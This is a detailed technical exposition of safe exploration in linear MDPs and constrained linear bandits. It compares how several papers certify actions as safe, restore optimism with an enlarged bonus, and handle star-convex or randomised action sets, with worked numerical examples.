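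A more serious difficulty is that the count applies to each state and step separately. With 1,000 states, three steps and a margin of 0.3 everywhere, the learner would need at least 4.9 million plays, but 10,000 episodes contain only 30,000 actions. In an infinite state space, it may never see the same state twice. The error probability of 2/K also covers only one state and step. This procedure is therefore an inadequate way to relax the assumption for large state spaces, which are the reason for using linear features.

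Pooling the data would avoid the problem. The cost of every safe action is linear in its feature vector, so one least-squares estimate γ̂ of γ_h can serve all states. Suppose that the learner plays a₀(s) whenever

⟨φ(s,a₀(s)), γ̂⟩ + 3β‖φ(s,a₀(s))‖_{Λ⁻¹} > τ,

where β is the radius of the confidence set. This can happen only while the uncertainty ‖φ(s,a₀(s))‖_{Λ⁻¹} exceeds margin/(4β). With λ = 1, the elliptical potential lemma limits the number of such rounds at each step h to 32β²d log(1 + K)/margin², where the margin is now the smallest over all states. The bound does not depend on the number of states, though it is of order d²/margin² because β² is itself of order d.

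The single-step problem of Pacchiano and colleagues is simpler because the safe action is the same in every round, so one count of its plays is enough. Over T rounds, their learner plays the safe action between 8 log(2T/δ)/margin² and 32 log(2T/δ)/margin² times before it has estimated the margin adequately.

All these procedures still require a known safe action and a positive margin. If the margin is zero, the stopping rule is never satisfied while the estimates are accurate.

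### Setting the safe cost to zero

Roknilamouki and colleagues assume that the safe action in every state has a cost of zero. They point out that the general case reduces to this one by subtracting the safe action's cost from every cost and from the threshold, which leaves the same actions safe. For example, if τ = 0.5 and the safe action's cost is 0.2, its new cost is 0 and the new threshold is 0.3.

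The threshold τ in Roknilamouki and colleagues' work equals the margin τ − τ_h(s) in Amani and colleagues' notation, so a factor of 1/τ in the former's bounds corresponds to 1/(τ − τ_h(s)) when the two papers' bounds are compared.

Subtracting a constant τ₀ keeps costs linear in the same features. Since ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(S)⟩ = 1, the constant itself equals ⟨φ(s,a), τ₀μ_h(S)⟩. If the safe cost varies with the state, the shifted cost is instead linear in the difference between two feature vectors:

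c_h(s,a) − τ_h(s) = ⟨φ(s,a) − φ(s,a₀(s)), γ_h⟩.

The algorithm of Roknilamouki and colleagues regresses costs on these differences. The threshold then also varies with the state, so a bound with a single threshold has to use the smallest margin. Shifted costs can also be negative, for instance when an action has a lower cost than the safe one. The translation helps only when the learner knows the cost τ_h(s).

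### A known safe policy in place of a known action

Together, the actions a₀(s) form a policy that is safe in every state. When the constraint is a budget for the whole episode, the learner can start with only a policy whose expected total cost from the initial state is below the budget. It does not need to know whether that policy chooses low-cost actions in every state.

Zuo and Stradi (2026) study this case in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Their environments are small enough to represent in a table, and an adversary may change the losses, which replace rewards, between episodes. The learner knows one policy and an upper bound on its expected total cost. The given margin is the budget minus this bound, so it depends on what the learner has been told. The largest achievable margin, also called the Slater margin, is a property of the environment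 and equals the most slack that any policy has. If the budget is 1, the known bound is 0.95 and the lowest expected total cost of any policy is 0.2, the given margin is 0.05 and the largest achievable margin is 0.8.

The given margin limits how often the learner can try a new policy. Suppose an episode has two steps, so a policy the learner knows nothing about could have a cost as high as 2. The learner chooses randomly between the known policy and the new one, keeping the average cost within the budget of 1. It can choose the new policy in only 4.8% of episodes if the known policy's cost is bounded by 0.95, but in 44% if the bound is 0.2.

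The algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, called MA-OPS, therefore begins by looking for a better starting policy. It repeatedly computes an optimistic estimate of the largest achievable margin, takes the policy that attains this estimate as a candidate, and computes a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's margin. While collecting data, it mixes the candidate with the known policy, as in the example. The search ends when either the given margin or the candidate's pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic estimate. With high probability, the resulting policy has at least half the largest achievable margin. The search takes about 1/(given margin × largest achievable margin) episodes, ignoring factors for the size of the environment and the length of an episode. Afterwards, the main term of the regret depends on the larger margin instead of the given one.

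This method does not carry over directly to the per-step constraint, which rules out choosing at random between a safe policy and one that may be unsafe. The two margins have per-step counterparts. In some state, the known action may have a cost of 0.45 and another action a cost of 0.1, and a learner that has certified the lower-cost action could explore from it instead. However, the proof by Amani and colleagues also requires that the learner can take every blend of a₀(s) with any other action. The lower-cost action would have to meet the same condition, so their regret bound depends on the given margin.

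A policy known to be safe only in the states it normally visits is also not enough under the per-step constraint. If the learner departs from that policy, it may reach a state the policy does not normally visit, where it needs a safe action before it has any data.

### Is one safe action per state too much to ask?

The assumption is demanding when there are many states. It requires a known safe action a₀(s) for every state, including states not yet observed, and the exact cost of that action. Amani and colleagues give the usual reply, that both are available in practice. The safe action could be a company's current strategy, or a cost-neutral action that earns little reward but is far from the threshold.

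The assumption that a safe action is known is plausible when one simple rule gives that action in every state. In the notification example of Pacchiano and colleagues, the company can always send nothing, and an unsent message cannot drive a customer away. The safe action is the same in every state, its cost is known without any data, and the margin is nearly the whole threshold.

The assumption is less convincing when the safe action comes from existing practice. A company has records only of the situations that its own strategy produced, and a learner that behaves differently will meet others. Even good records may supply a safe action without a margin. If the company sets τ at the cost of its current strategy, so that the new system may never do worse, the margin is zero. Khezeli and Bitar avoid this by setting the threshold a fixed amount below the baseline. In their clinical example,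 the baseline would be the best treatment combination known so far, and a patient's expected response may fall short of it by that amount. Someone has to decide that such a loss is acceptable, because no algorithm can create a margin that the threshold doesn't allow.

Doing nothing is not always safe. A car on a motorway, for example, cannot safely stop. In the single-step problem the zero vector has zero cost whatever the parameter is, but a linear MDP has no zero feature vector, so the safety of a null action has to be assumed for each environment. The Frozen Lake simulation of Amani and colleagues shows how that assumption can fail. The learner moves on a grid and goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.05. The cost of a move is the probability of entering a danger state, and the threshold is 0.1. Beside a single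 danger state, moving away from it has zero cost. In a corridor with danger on both sides, the best available action is to move along the corridor, which has a cost of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 and therefore zero margin.

Another objection to assuming that the costs are known exactly is that they may determine the cost parameter γ_h. Each known cost gives a linear equation in the d unknown entries of γ_h. If the safe actions of d states have linearly independent features, the learner can solve for γ_h and work out every true safe set before taking any action. For example, with safe features (1,0) and (0,1) and known costs 0.2 and 0.3, the parameter must be (0.2, 0.3). The algorithm of Amani and colleagues does not use this, since in each state it relies only on the cost of that state's own safe action. The cost parameter is therefore really unknown only if the safe actions' features span fewer than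 d dimensions. Upper bounds on the costs are easier to obtain and reveal less about γ_h, so they are a more natural assumption in a large state space.

The safety guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ provided that the assumption about the known safe actions is true, so δ does not include the risk that whoever supplies those actions is wrong about them. Suppose the designer states a cost of 0.2 for an action that really costs 0.45, with τ = 0.5. The known action is still safe, but the learner calculates that it can put a weight of 0.375 on an untested action. If that action costs 1, the first blend costs 0.625 × 0.45 + 0.375 ≈ 0.66, well above the threshold.

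## The estimated safe set: choosing only actions certified by the data

Apart from the known safe action, the learner may take only actions that its cost data certify. At each step h it fits the cost parameter γ_h by least squares, which gives an estimate γ̂, a Gram matrix Λ and a confidence ellipsoid of radius β. The highest cost that any parameter in the ellipsoid assigns to an action is

⟨φ(s,a), γ̂⟩ + β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹},

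the estimated cost plus β times the uncertainty. The estimated safe set consists of the actions for which this bound is at most τ. Uncertainty therefore counts against an action here, whereas in the reward estimate it counts in the action's favour. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) uses the same rule in the single-step problem and calls the resulting set a "conservative inner approximation", since each action in it must be safe for every plausible parameter and not just the true one.

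In a linear MDP with τ < 1, this plain version of the test leaves the learner with no action to take at the start, not even a₀(s). The radius β is at least √(λd), because γ_h may be as long as √d and the regulariser pulls the estimate towards zero. Every feature vector has length at least 1/√d, because ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(S)⟩ = 1 and μ_h(S) has length at most √d. Before any data is collected, γ̂ = 0 and Λ = λI, so the bound is β‖φ(s,a)‖/√λ, which is at least 1 and therefore exceeds τ. The test has to use the known cost τ_h(s) as well.

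### Two ways to use the known cost

Amani and colleagues do this by projection, a device from the single-step algorithm of Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. Write φ₀ for φ(s,a₀(s)) and split the feature vector of an action into a multiple of φ₀ and a remainder y orthogonal to it:

φ(s,a) = qφ₀ + y, with q = ⟨φ(s,a), φ₀⟩/‖φ₀‖².

The cost splits the same way, into qτ_h(s) + ⟨y, γ_h⟩. The learner knows the first term and has to estimate only the second. Roknilamouki and colleagues instead subtract the safe action's features to get x = φ(s,a) − φ₀, so the cost is τ_h(s) + ⟨x, γ_h⟩.

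| | Projection | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that represents an action | y, the part of φ(s,a) orthogonal to φ₀ | x = φ(s,a) − φ₀ |
| Known part of the cost | qτ_h(s) | τ_h(s) |
| Regression target for observation i | observed cost − q_iτ_h(s) | observed cost − τ_h(s_i) |
| Regressions at each step h | one for every state | one |

The last row follows from the one above it. With projection, the learner splits all its past feature vectors along the φ₀ of the state it is currently assessing, so every y_i and every target changes with that state. With differences, the learner uses the safe action of the state s_i in which each past observation occurred, so it can use the same regression for every state.

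Even when there are infinitely many states, the learner needs a regression only for those in which it has to choose or evaluate an action. In episode k, these include the states that followed step h in all k − 1 earlier episodes. The learner doesn't have to go through the data again for each state. Projection amounts to fitting γ_h by ordinary regularised least squares among the vectors that give a₀(s) its known cost, and the learner can compute that fit from the unprojected Gram matrix and the single vector Σ_i (observed cost)_i φ_i, with a little linear algebra for each state. The projected Gram matrix has no inverse because it is zero along φ₀, so the algorithm uses a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only on the directions orthogonal to φ₀.

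Using feature differences is simpler than projection, but it discards some data. When the agent plays a₀(s), the difference x is 0, so the observation adds nothing to the regression. With projection, playing the safe action in one state still gives information about other states, unless the safe actions in those states have feature vectors parallel to that of the action played.

### Why certified actions are safe

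Suppose the true parameter lies in the ellipsoid. In the notation of differences, with γ̂ and Λ from that regression, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

c_h(s,a) = τ_h(s) + ⟨x, γ_h⟩ ≤ τ_h(s) + ⟨x, γ̂⟩ + β‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

For a certified action, the right-hand side is at most τ, so the action is safe. For the known safe action a₀(s), x is zero and the right-hand side is τ_h(s), which is below τ, so the estimated safe set always contains a₀(s). The proof for projection is the same, with qτ_h(s) replacing τ_h(s) and y replacing x. For a₀(s), q is 1 and y is zero.

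The same inequality shows that, while the ellipsoid is valid, the learner never certifies an action whose cost exceeds τ. For an action with cost below τ, the bound exceeds the true cost by at most 2β times the uncertainty, so the learner is sure to certify the action once the uncertainty falls to (τ − c_h(s,a))/(2β). Actions with costs close to τ take longest to certify, and the best safe action may well be one of them. Until the learner certifies the best safe action, the usual argument for optimism does not apply.

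A single event makes the ellipsoids for all states valid at once, even though each state has its own regression and there may be infinitely many states. Let v = Σ_i φ_iη_i be the accumulated noise in the unprojected regression. At state s, the size of the noise term is the maximum of ⟨u,v⟩/‖u‖_Λ over vectors u orthogonal to φ₀. This is at most ‖v‖_{Λ⁻¹}, the maximum over all vectors u. The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues on ‖v‖_{Λ⁻¹} therefore covers every state.

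The radius is where the two papers differ most in practice. With noise of size σ, the costs require only

β = σ√(d log((2 + 2T/λ)/δ)) + √(λd),

and Roknilamouki and colleagues use this value for the safe set. Amani and colleagues use a single β for costs and values, the larger of this expression and c·dH√log(dT/δ), where c is an unspecified constant. Only the value estimates need the larger radius, so using it for costs makes the safe set more cautious than it has to be. For the settings of their simulation (d = 5, H = 3, σ = 0.01, λ = 1), the first expression is about 2.3 and the second about 61c. In the simulation itself they treat β as a tuning parameter. It recorded no violations, but that is not a test of the radius in the theorem.

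The estimated safe set can lose actions from one episode to the next, since a few unlucky observations can raise an action's estimate back over the threshold. The learner could still keep such an action, because every action it has ever certified is safe if the ellipsoids are valid throughout the run.

### A two-dimensional example

Let d = 2, with one state and one step. The actions have features (1 − u, u) for u between 0 and 1. The known safe action is u = 0, its known cost is 0.2, and τ = 0.5. The true cost parameter is (0.2, 0.8), so an action costs 0.2 + 0.6u and is safe if u is at most 0.5. These features lie on a line, as they must in any two-dimensional linear MDP, so only one number is unknown. With σ = 0.01, δ = 0.01, T = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the formula for the costs gives β ≈ 0.203.

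There are three candidate actions, u = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The learner gathers data by playing u = 0.1 again and again, and for simplicity the noise in its estimates cancels out. Under projection, y is just the second coordinate u, and q = 1 − u. Before any data, the bound for u = 0.1 is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.203 × 0.1/√0.01 ≈ 0.383, so the learner may play it at once. After ten plays, the Gram matrix has the entry 0.01 + 10 × 0.1² = 0.11 in the second direction, and the estimate of the unknown 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.727. The bound for u = 0.2 is then

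0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.727 + 0.203 × 0.2/√0.11 ≈ 0.428,

and the learner certifies that action too. Each cell below gives the bound under projection and then under differences, in bold where it is at most 0.5.

| Action | True cost | Before any data | After 10 observations | After 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.1 (played) | 0.26 | **0.383 / 0.487** | **0.314 / 0.320** | **0.266 / 0.266** |
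| u = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.567 / 0.775 | **0.428 / 0.440** | **0.333 / 0.333** |
| u = 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.933 / 1.350 | 0.656 / 0.679 | **0.465 / 0.466** |
| u = 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.666 / 2.500 | 1.112 / 1.159 | 0.731 / 0.731 |

The learner certifies none of the three candidates at the start, one after 10 observations and two after 1,000. It never certifies u = 0.8, whose bound falls towards 0.68 but no lower. The two constructions differ noticeably at the start but barely after 1,000 observations.

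A safe action may not be certified within the run. The action u = 0.49 has a cost of 0.494, and the learner would need about 27,000 plays of u = 0.1 alone to certify it, nearly three times the length of the run. Each play of u = 0.4 gives 16 times as much information, so fewer than 2,000 would be enough. The learner should therefore move on to longer blends as soon as it has certified them.

The bounds in the "before any data" column are looser than they need to be. Because costs never exceed 1, all blends up to u = 0.375, including u = 0.2, are certain to be safe before the first observation, as in the earlier example with the same threshold and safe cost. Neither construction uses this limit on costs, because an ellipsoid around the parameter doesn't account for their range. Capping each endpoint's bound at 1 would be a simple improvement.

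If there were a third feature and the safe action were (1,0,0), playing blends of that action with (0,1,0) 1,000 times would not change the projection bound for (0,0,1).

### Finding the best certified action

Checking one action takes one inequality. Choosing among all certified actions can be much harder. The learner wants the action that maximises

⟨φ(s,a), w⟩ + κβ‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹},

where w is the fitted value parameter, Λ is the Gram matrix of that fit, and κ > 1 enlarges the bonus to make up for the restricted choice. LSVI-UCB can simply try every action if there are finitely many. A safe learner needs the blends between a₀(s) and the other actions, so it has infinitely many to consider.

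Amani and colleagues warn that maximising the objective over the certified set can be intractable even when the feature set is convex. *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2023) traces the difficulty to the bonus, which makes the objective convex and therefore easy to minimise but hard to maximise. The maximum of a convex function over a polytope lies at a corner, and a cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners. The problem is NP-hard even without a safety constraint, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Amani and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the form of the certified set, but the bound in the safety test is a linear function plus a norm, which is convex, so the certified part of a convex feature set is convex too.

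Amani and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulation by using finite star-convex sets. Such a set is a union of N line segments, each running from φ₀ to the feature vector of some action a_i. It still contains infinitely many actions, but the learner has to compare only N + 1 of them:

1. For each segment, compute the bound M on the cost of its far end a_i. If M is at most τ, the whole segment is certified.
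2. Otherwise, the largest certified fraction of the segment is α = (τ − τ_h(s))/(M − τ_h(s)), as before. (Amani and colleagues suggest a line search, but the formula makes it unnecessary.)
3. Evaluate the objective at φ₀ and at the last certified point of each segment, and take the best. No point in between can do better, since a convex function on a segment is largest at one of the ends.

With N = 100, as in the simulation, this takes 101 evaluations per state. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) also obtains better regret guarantees for sets of this kind in the single-step problem. However, these sets restrict the choice of actions. The learner can blend each a_i with the safe action but not with another a_i, and the number of segments needed to come close to every direction grows exponentially with d. In their driving simulation, Roknilamouki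 and colleagues use a cruder method, dividing the action space into a grid of 1/8 by 1/8 cells.

For convex action sets in the single-step problem, approximations with guarantees exist. Afsharrad and colleagues replace the ellipsoid around the reward parameter with a larger polytope that has only 2d corners. The learner then solves one convex problem per corner and keeps the best solution. This approximation increases the regret bound by a factor of √d but does not affect safety, because the cost ellipsoid does not change.

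Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, reduce the computation further. Their algorithm, S-COLTS, adds random noise to the estimates of both the reward and the cost parameters and finds the best action as if the noisy values were true. This adds only linear constraints to those that define the action set, whereas the uncertainty term would add cone constraints. This action may be unsafe, so the algorithm moves it along the segment towards the safe action until it passes the test. The regret bound is of order √(d³T), the same as for the approximation with 2d convex problems, and with high probability the learner still never violates the constraint.

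## Restoring optimism, and why the shape of the action set matters

Restricting the learner to the estimated safe set keeps it safe but breaks the regret proof. That proof relies on optimism, which LSVI-UCB establishes by comparing maxima over the same actions. A safe learner maximises only over the actions it has certified, so if the best safe action is missing from the estimated set, the learner's estimate can fall below V_h^⋆(s).

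The best safe action is often missing from the estimated safe set. In the two-dimensional example, an action costs 0.2 + 0.6u and the threshold is 0.5. If reward rises with u, the best safe action is u = 0.5, whose cost is exactly at the threshold. With accurate estimates, the upper bound on that cost stays above 0.5 as long as any uncertainty remains, so the set excludes it. The same happens on every segment where reward rises with distance from the known safe action and the far end is unsafe.

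### Why the ordinary bonus fails

Suppose there is one state and one step, and τ = 0.5. Three actions have the features (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the learner can also blend the known safe action with either of the others.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known safe action | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The learner already knows the known action and C well. Its estimates for B happen to be exactly right, but the confidence intervals for B's reward and cost still extend ρ to either side. The highest plausible cost of B is then 0.5 + ρ, so the learner can go a fraction 0.3/(0.3 + ρ) of the way towards B. With the ordinary bonus of LSVI-UCB, the optimistic reward of that blend is

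(1 + ρ) · 0.3/(0.3 + ρ).

For ρ = 0.5 this is 1.5 × 0.375 ≈ 0.56, well below C's 0.8. The learner therefore plays C, which gives it no information about B, and it loses 0.2 per round for the rest of the run.

B would look better with less uncertainty, since its optimistic reward is 0.77 for ρ = 0.15 and 0.97 for ρ = 0.015. Optimism normally makes uncertain actions look better. Here, uncertainty raises the bonus but shrinks the certified fraction by more, so the actions that the learner most needs to explore are the least attractive.

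### The certified fraction and the factor κ

Amani and colleagues repair the proof by multiplying the bonus by a factor κ > 1. They replace the missing best action with a blend that the learner can certify as safe, then choose κ large enough to make up for the difference in value.

Let a⋆ be the best safe action in state s at step h, with feature vector φ⋆. As before, φ₀ is the feature vector of the known safe action, y⋆ is the part of φ⋆ orthogonal to φ₀, and the margin is τ − τ_h(s). Write ρ for β times the uncertainty of y⋆ in the cost regression. Suppose the confidence sets are valid and, as the induction hypothesis, V_{h+1}^k ≥ V_{h+1}^⋆. If the learner has certified a⋆, the proof for LSVI-UCB applies unchanged. If not, consider the blend αφ⋆ + (1 − α)φ₀, with α as large as the safety test allows.

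1. **The certified fraction.** The cost estimate for a⋆ is at most ρ too high, and the safety test adds another ρ. The highest plausible cost M is therefore at most c_h(s,a⋆) + 2ρ, which is at most τ + 2ρ because a⋆ is safe. Inserting this into α = (τ − τ_h(s))/(M − τ_h(s)) gives

   α ≥ margin/(margin + 2ρ).

2. **The true value of the blend.** Q_h^⋆ is linear in the features, so the blend is worth αV_h^⋆(s) + (1 − α)Q_h^⋆(s,a₀(s)). Since rewards are nonnegative, so is the second term, and the blend is worth at least αV_h^⋆(s).

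3. **The surplus bonus.** By the error formula and the induction hypothesis, the fitted value of the blend is too low by at most β times its uncertainty. The bonus is κβ times that uncertainty, which leaves a surplus of (κ − 1)β times the uncertainty. This surplus is at least (κ − 1)αρ.

4. **The choice of κ.** The learner's estimate for the blend is therefore at least α(V_h^⋆(s) + (κ − 1)ρ). For this to reach V_h^⋆(s), the surplus (κ − 1)ρ must be at least (1/α − 1)V_h^⋆(s). By step 1, 1/α − 1 is at most 2ρ/margin. It is therefore enough that κ − 1 ≥ 2V_h^⋆(s)/margin, and since no value exceeds H, the learner can use

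   κ = 2H/margin + 1.

Capping the estimate at H preserves optimism because V_h^⋆(s) is also at most H. The learner's maximum over its certified actions is at least its estimate for the blend, so V_h^k(s) ≥ V_h^⋆(s) and the induction continues.

Step 3 compares the uncertainty from the value regression with the uncertainty from the projected cost regression. The projected uncertainty cannot be larger because, as with the noise term in the safety proof, projection takes a maximum over fewer vectors. The factor α appears because the blend's component orthogonal to φ₀ is αy⋆.

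The uncertainty ρ cancels in step 4, so the learner can fix κ before it has any data. If ρ is large, the certified blend is far from a⋆ but has a large bonus. As ρ shrinks, the blend approaches a⋆ and the bonus shrinks with it. Suppose that the margin is 0.3, H = 10 and V_h^⋆(s) = 10, so κ ≈ 68:

| ρ | Guaranteed fraction α | Value of the blend, at least | Surplus bonus, at least | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
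| 0.15 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.015 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.0015 | 0.99 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 10 |

The guaranteed fraction allows for the worst error the confidence set permits. With accurate estimates and ρ = 0.15, the learner could certify a fraction of 0.67 instead of 0.50.

In the example with actions B and C, H = 1 and κ ≈ 7.7. At ρ = 0.5, the optimistic reward of the blend towards B rises from 0.56 to 1.81, which the algorithm caps at 1. That is more than C offers, so the learner now explores B.

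The derivation relies on LSVI-UCB's error formula, which needs a new proof when the set of allowed actions depends on the data. Pacchiano and colleagues note that combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost comes from their earlier work on bandits.

### What nonnegative rewards contribute

The proof uses nonnegative rewards only to drop the term (1 − α)Q_h^⋆(s,a₀(s)). Keeping that term shows what the bonus really has to cover. Moving from a⋆ to the blend loses a fraction 1 − α of the difference in value between a⋆ and the known safe action, so it would be enough to take

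κ = 2(V_h^⋆(s) − Q_h^⋆(s,a₀(s)))/margin + 1.

If rewards could range from −1 to 1, this difference could be as large as 2H, and κ would have to be 4H/margin + 1. Nonnegativity is mostly a convention, because adding a constant to every reward in a linear MDP preserves linearity and doesn't change the regret. However, a wider range of rewards requires a larger bonus.

The formula also shows that κ = 2H/margin + 1 is larger than necessary when the known action is already good. If H = 10, the margin is 0.3, and the known action followed by the best safe policy is worth at most 1 less than the optimum, then κ ≈ 7.7 suffices instead of 68. The learner can use the smaller factor only if it is given this bound in advance. In their single-step problem, Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the safe action's reward r₀ is known, and their regret bound depends on (1 − r₀)/margin, where 1 − r₀ is the most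 that any action could gain over the safe one.

### Alternatives to a uniformly larger bonus

A single factor κ enlarges the bonus of every action, including actions that the learner certified long ago and the known safe action itself. Roknilamouki and colleagues leave the ordinary bonus as it is and add a second one for safety:

bonus = β₁‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹} + (2H/margin) · β₂‖φ(s,a) − φ₀‖_{Λ_c⁻¹}.

Here Λ and Λ_c are the Gram matrices of the value and cost regressions, and β₁ and β₂ are the corresponding radii. The certified fraction has the same lower bound as before, with ρ now equal to β₂ times the uncertainty of φ⋆ − φ₀. The safety bonus of the blend is α(2H/margin)ρ, which is at least (1 − α)H and so covers the lost value. (The main text of their paper misprints the bound as α ≥ 1 − margin/(margin + 2ρ), under which the guarantee would weaken as data accumulated. The proof in the appendix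 has the correct version.)

The separate bonus is zero for the known safe action, whose cost is known. It also applies the large factor 2H/margin only to the smaller radius. In the simulation settings used by Amani and colleagues, the radius is about 2.3 for costs and about 61c for values, where c is an unspecified constant. Suppose the margin is 0.3. Since H = 3, 2H/margin is 20 and κ is 21, so the single bonus is about 1,281c times the uncertainty of the action. The separate bonuses are about 61c times the value uncertainty and 46 times the cost uncertainty. If c were 1 and the two uncertainties were equal, the separate bonuses would add up to about one twelfth of the single bonus.

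Hutchinson and colleagues avoid an enlarged bonus altogether in the single-step problem. They treat it as a choice of direction, because the best action always lies as far along its direction as the constraint and the action set allow. In each round, their algorithm ROFUL does the following:

1. It forms an optimistic set of all actions whose lowest plausible cost is at most τ. With high probability, this set contains every safe action.
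2. It finds the action in that set with the highest optimistic reward, using only the ordinary bonus.
3. It moves from that action towards the safe one until the blend passes the safety test, and plays the blend.

In the example with ρ = 0.5, the lowest plausible cost of B is 0, so B is in the optimistic set. Its optimistic reward of 1.5 is higher than C's, so the learner plays the blend that goes 0.375 of the way towards B. The lower bound on the certified fraction still holds, because an action whose lowest plausible cost is at most τ has a highest plausible cost of at most τ + 2ρ. The learner still loses reward by stopping short, but the proof adds this loss to the regret instead of covering it with a bonus, and the regret is of the same order as with an enlarged bonus. In practice, Hutchinson and colleagues find that ROFUL does better when the constraint is less restrictive.

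### Star-convexity

All these methods stop partway between the known action and another one, so the stopping point must itself be an action that the learner can take. Amani and colleagues therefore assume that the feature vectors available in each state s form a star-convex set around φ₀. For every action a and every α between 0 and 1, some action must have the feature vector

αφ(s,a) + (1 − α)φ₀.

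Their proof bases the existence of α on the assumption that a safe action is known, which guarantees only that α = 0 is possible. The lower bound on α requires the whole segment.

Star-convexity is weaker than convexity, which earlier work on safe bandits assumed. A convex set contains the segment between any two of its points, whereas a set that is star-convex around φ₀ only needs to contain the segment from each of its points to φ₀. For example, a set of line segments that meet at φ₀ is star-convex but generally not convex.

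In a linear MDP, a blended action is a mixture in a strong sense. Its reward and cost are weighted averages, and its next state has the same distribution as if a coin had chosen between the two original actions. The assumption is most plausible when actions differ in strength, as with a dose or a steering correction, and their effects are roughly proportional to that strength. It is implausible for a choice between distinct options. Roknilamouki and colleagues give the example of a car that can either wait at an intersection or accelerate hard to merge ahead of another car, with no permitted action in between. (They handle such sets with a two-phase algorithm that first explores close to the known safe action.)

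### Is the segment necessary?

Amani and colleagues give an example with one state, one step and two actions. The known safe action has the feature vector (1,0), reward 0 and cost 0. The other action has the feature vector (0,1), reward 1 and cost 1. The threshold is τ = 2, so both actions are safe. They argue that if the action set doesn't include the segment between the two feature vectors, the learner will keep playing the known action and never discover that the other one is better.

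The example doesn't establish this, because costs in their model never exceed 1. With a threshold of 2, every action is known to be safe from the start, so the learner can try the second one. At most, the example shows a weakness in their algorithm, whose safety test ignores the upper limit on costs. If the confidence radius is large enough, the test rejects the second action at the start, and playing the known safe action never changes that result.

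The argument becomes sound if the two feature vectors stay the same, τ is 0.5, and the costs and rewards are changed slightly. The known action has cost 0.2 and reward 0, and the second action has reward 1 and a cost of either 0.3 or 0.9. The learner cannot tell which, because the known action's features give no information about the second coordinate of the cost parameter. If the cost is 0.9, a safe learner must avoid the second action throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. By the earlier argument for a zero margin, the learner avoids the second action just as reliably when the cost is 0.3, so its expected regret is then at least (1 − δ)K. For K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is 9,900 out of a possible 10,000.

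This time the constraint has a margin of 0.3, but the learner has no action that would let it use that margin.

If the action set also includes the segment between the two feature vectors, the learner can immediately go 0.375 of the way towards the second action, because costs never exceed 1. This blend costs 0.2375 if the second action's cost is 0.3 and 0.4625 if it is 0.9. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the average of 182 observations is enough to distinguish these cases with an error probability of at most 1%. If the second action's cost is 0.3, the learner loses 0.625 in each of these rounds, or about 114 in total, and can then switch to that action.

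The learner doesn't always need the whole segment. Suppose we add only a third action, with feature vector (0.7, 0.3). Its cost is at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, so it is certainly safe, and each play gives information about the second action. If the second action's cost is 0.3, the learner will eventually certify it, even though the action set is not star-convex.

But if the second action's cost is exactly 0.5, this is not enough. No finite amount of noisy data can distinguish 0.5 from a cost slightly above it, so a learner that must be safe in both cases will almost never take the second action. It is left with the third action and loses 0.7 per round, however long it runs. On a full segment, it could move closer to the second action as its uncertainty shrank. So the part of the segment just below the threshold matters most for regret, while the part near the known action lets the learner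 start exploring.

### Creating the segment by randomising

A learner with only isolated actions can produce the missing averages by choosing at random. If it takes the second action with probability p and the known action otherwise, its average feature vector is (1 − p, p), which lies on the segment.

Amani and colleagues use this idea in their second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI. In each state, the algorithm chooses a probability distribution over actions and draws an action from it. It applies the same safety test as before, but to the distribution's average feature vector. Since the average feature vectors of all distributions form a convex set, the algorithm needs no assumption about the shape of the original set.

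The optimism proof barely changes. Instead of a blended action, the proof uses a policy that follows the best safe policy with probability α and otherwise takes the known safe action. The lower bound on α and the value of κ are the same. The only new step is to show that the average bonus of the actions drawn is at least the bonus of their average feature vector, which holds because a norm is convex. The regret bound has the same order as the deterministic algorithm's, but it holds with probability 1 − 3δ instead of 1 − 2δ because the proof must also bound how far the uncertainty of the action drawn deviates from its average.

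Randomising also makes the choice of action easier to compute. With finitely many actions, the expected score is linear in the action probabilities, and the distributions that pass the safety test form a convex set, so the learner solves a convex problem. The deterministic algorithm instead has to maximise a convex function, which can be intractable.

RSLUCB-QVI's guarantee is weaker because it satisfies only the averaged per-step limit. In the example where the second action costs 0.9, the best policy under this limit takes that action with probability 3/7, for an average cost of exactly 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, it takes the action about 4,286 times. These violations continue after the learner has identified the costs, because the best policy itself takes the unsafe action. With the segment available, a learner under the per-step constraint would approach a blended action of cost 0.5 and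 never take one above the threshold.

How much this matters depends on what the cost measures. If the cost is the probability of an accident, both policies have an accident probability of 0.5 per round before the draw, and it makes little difference whether the randomness comes from the learner or the environment. If the cost is the toxicity of a dose, one policy gives every patient a tolerable dose while the other gives three patients in seven a toxic one, so the averaged limit is a poor substitute for the per-step constraint.

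Pacchiano and colleagues nevertheless see good reasons to choose the averaged limit in many applications. They think constraining every action is often too restrictive, and relaxing the constraint can increase the expected reward. Their algorithm for the averaged limit also accepts arbitrary action sets, whereas their per-step algorithm requires star-convex ones.

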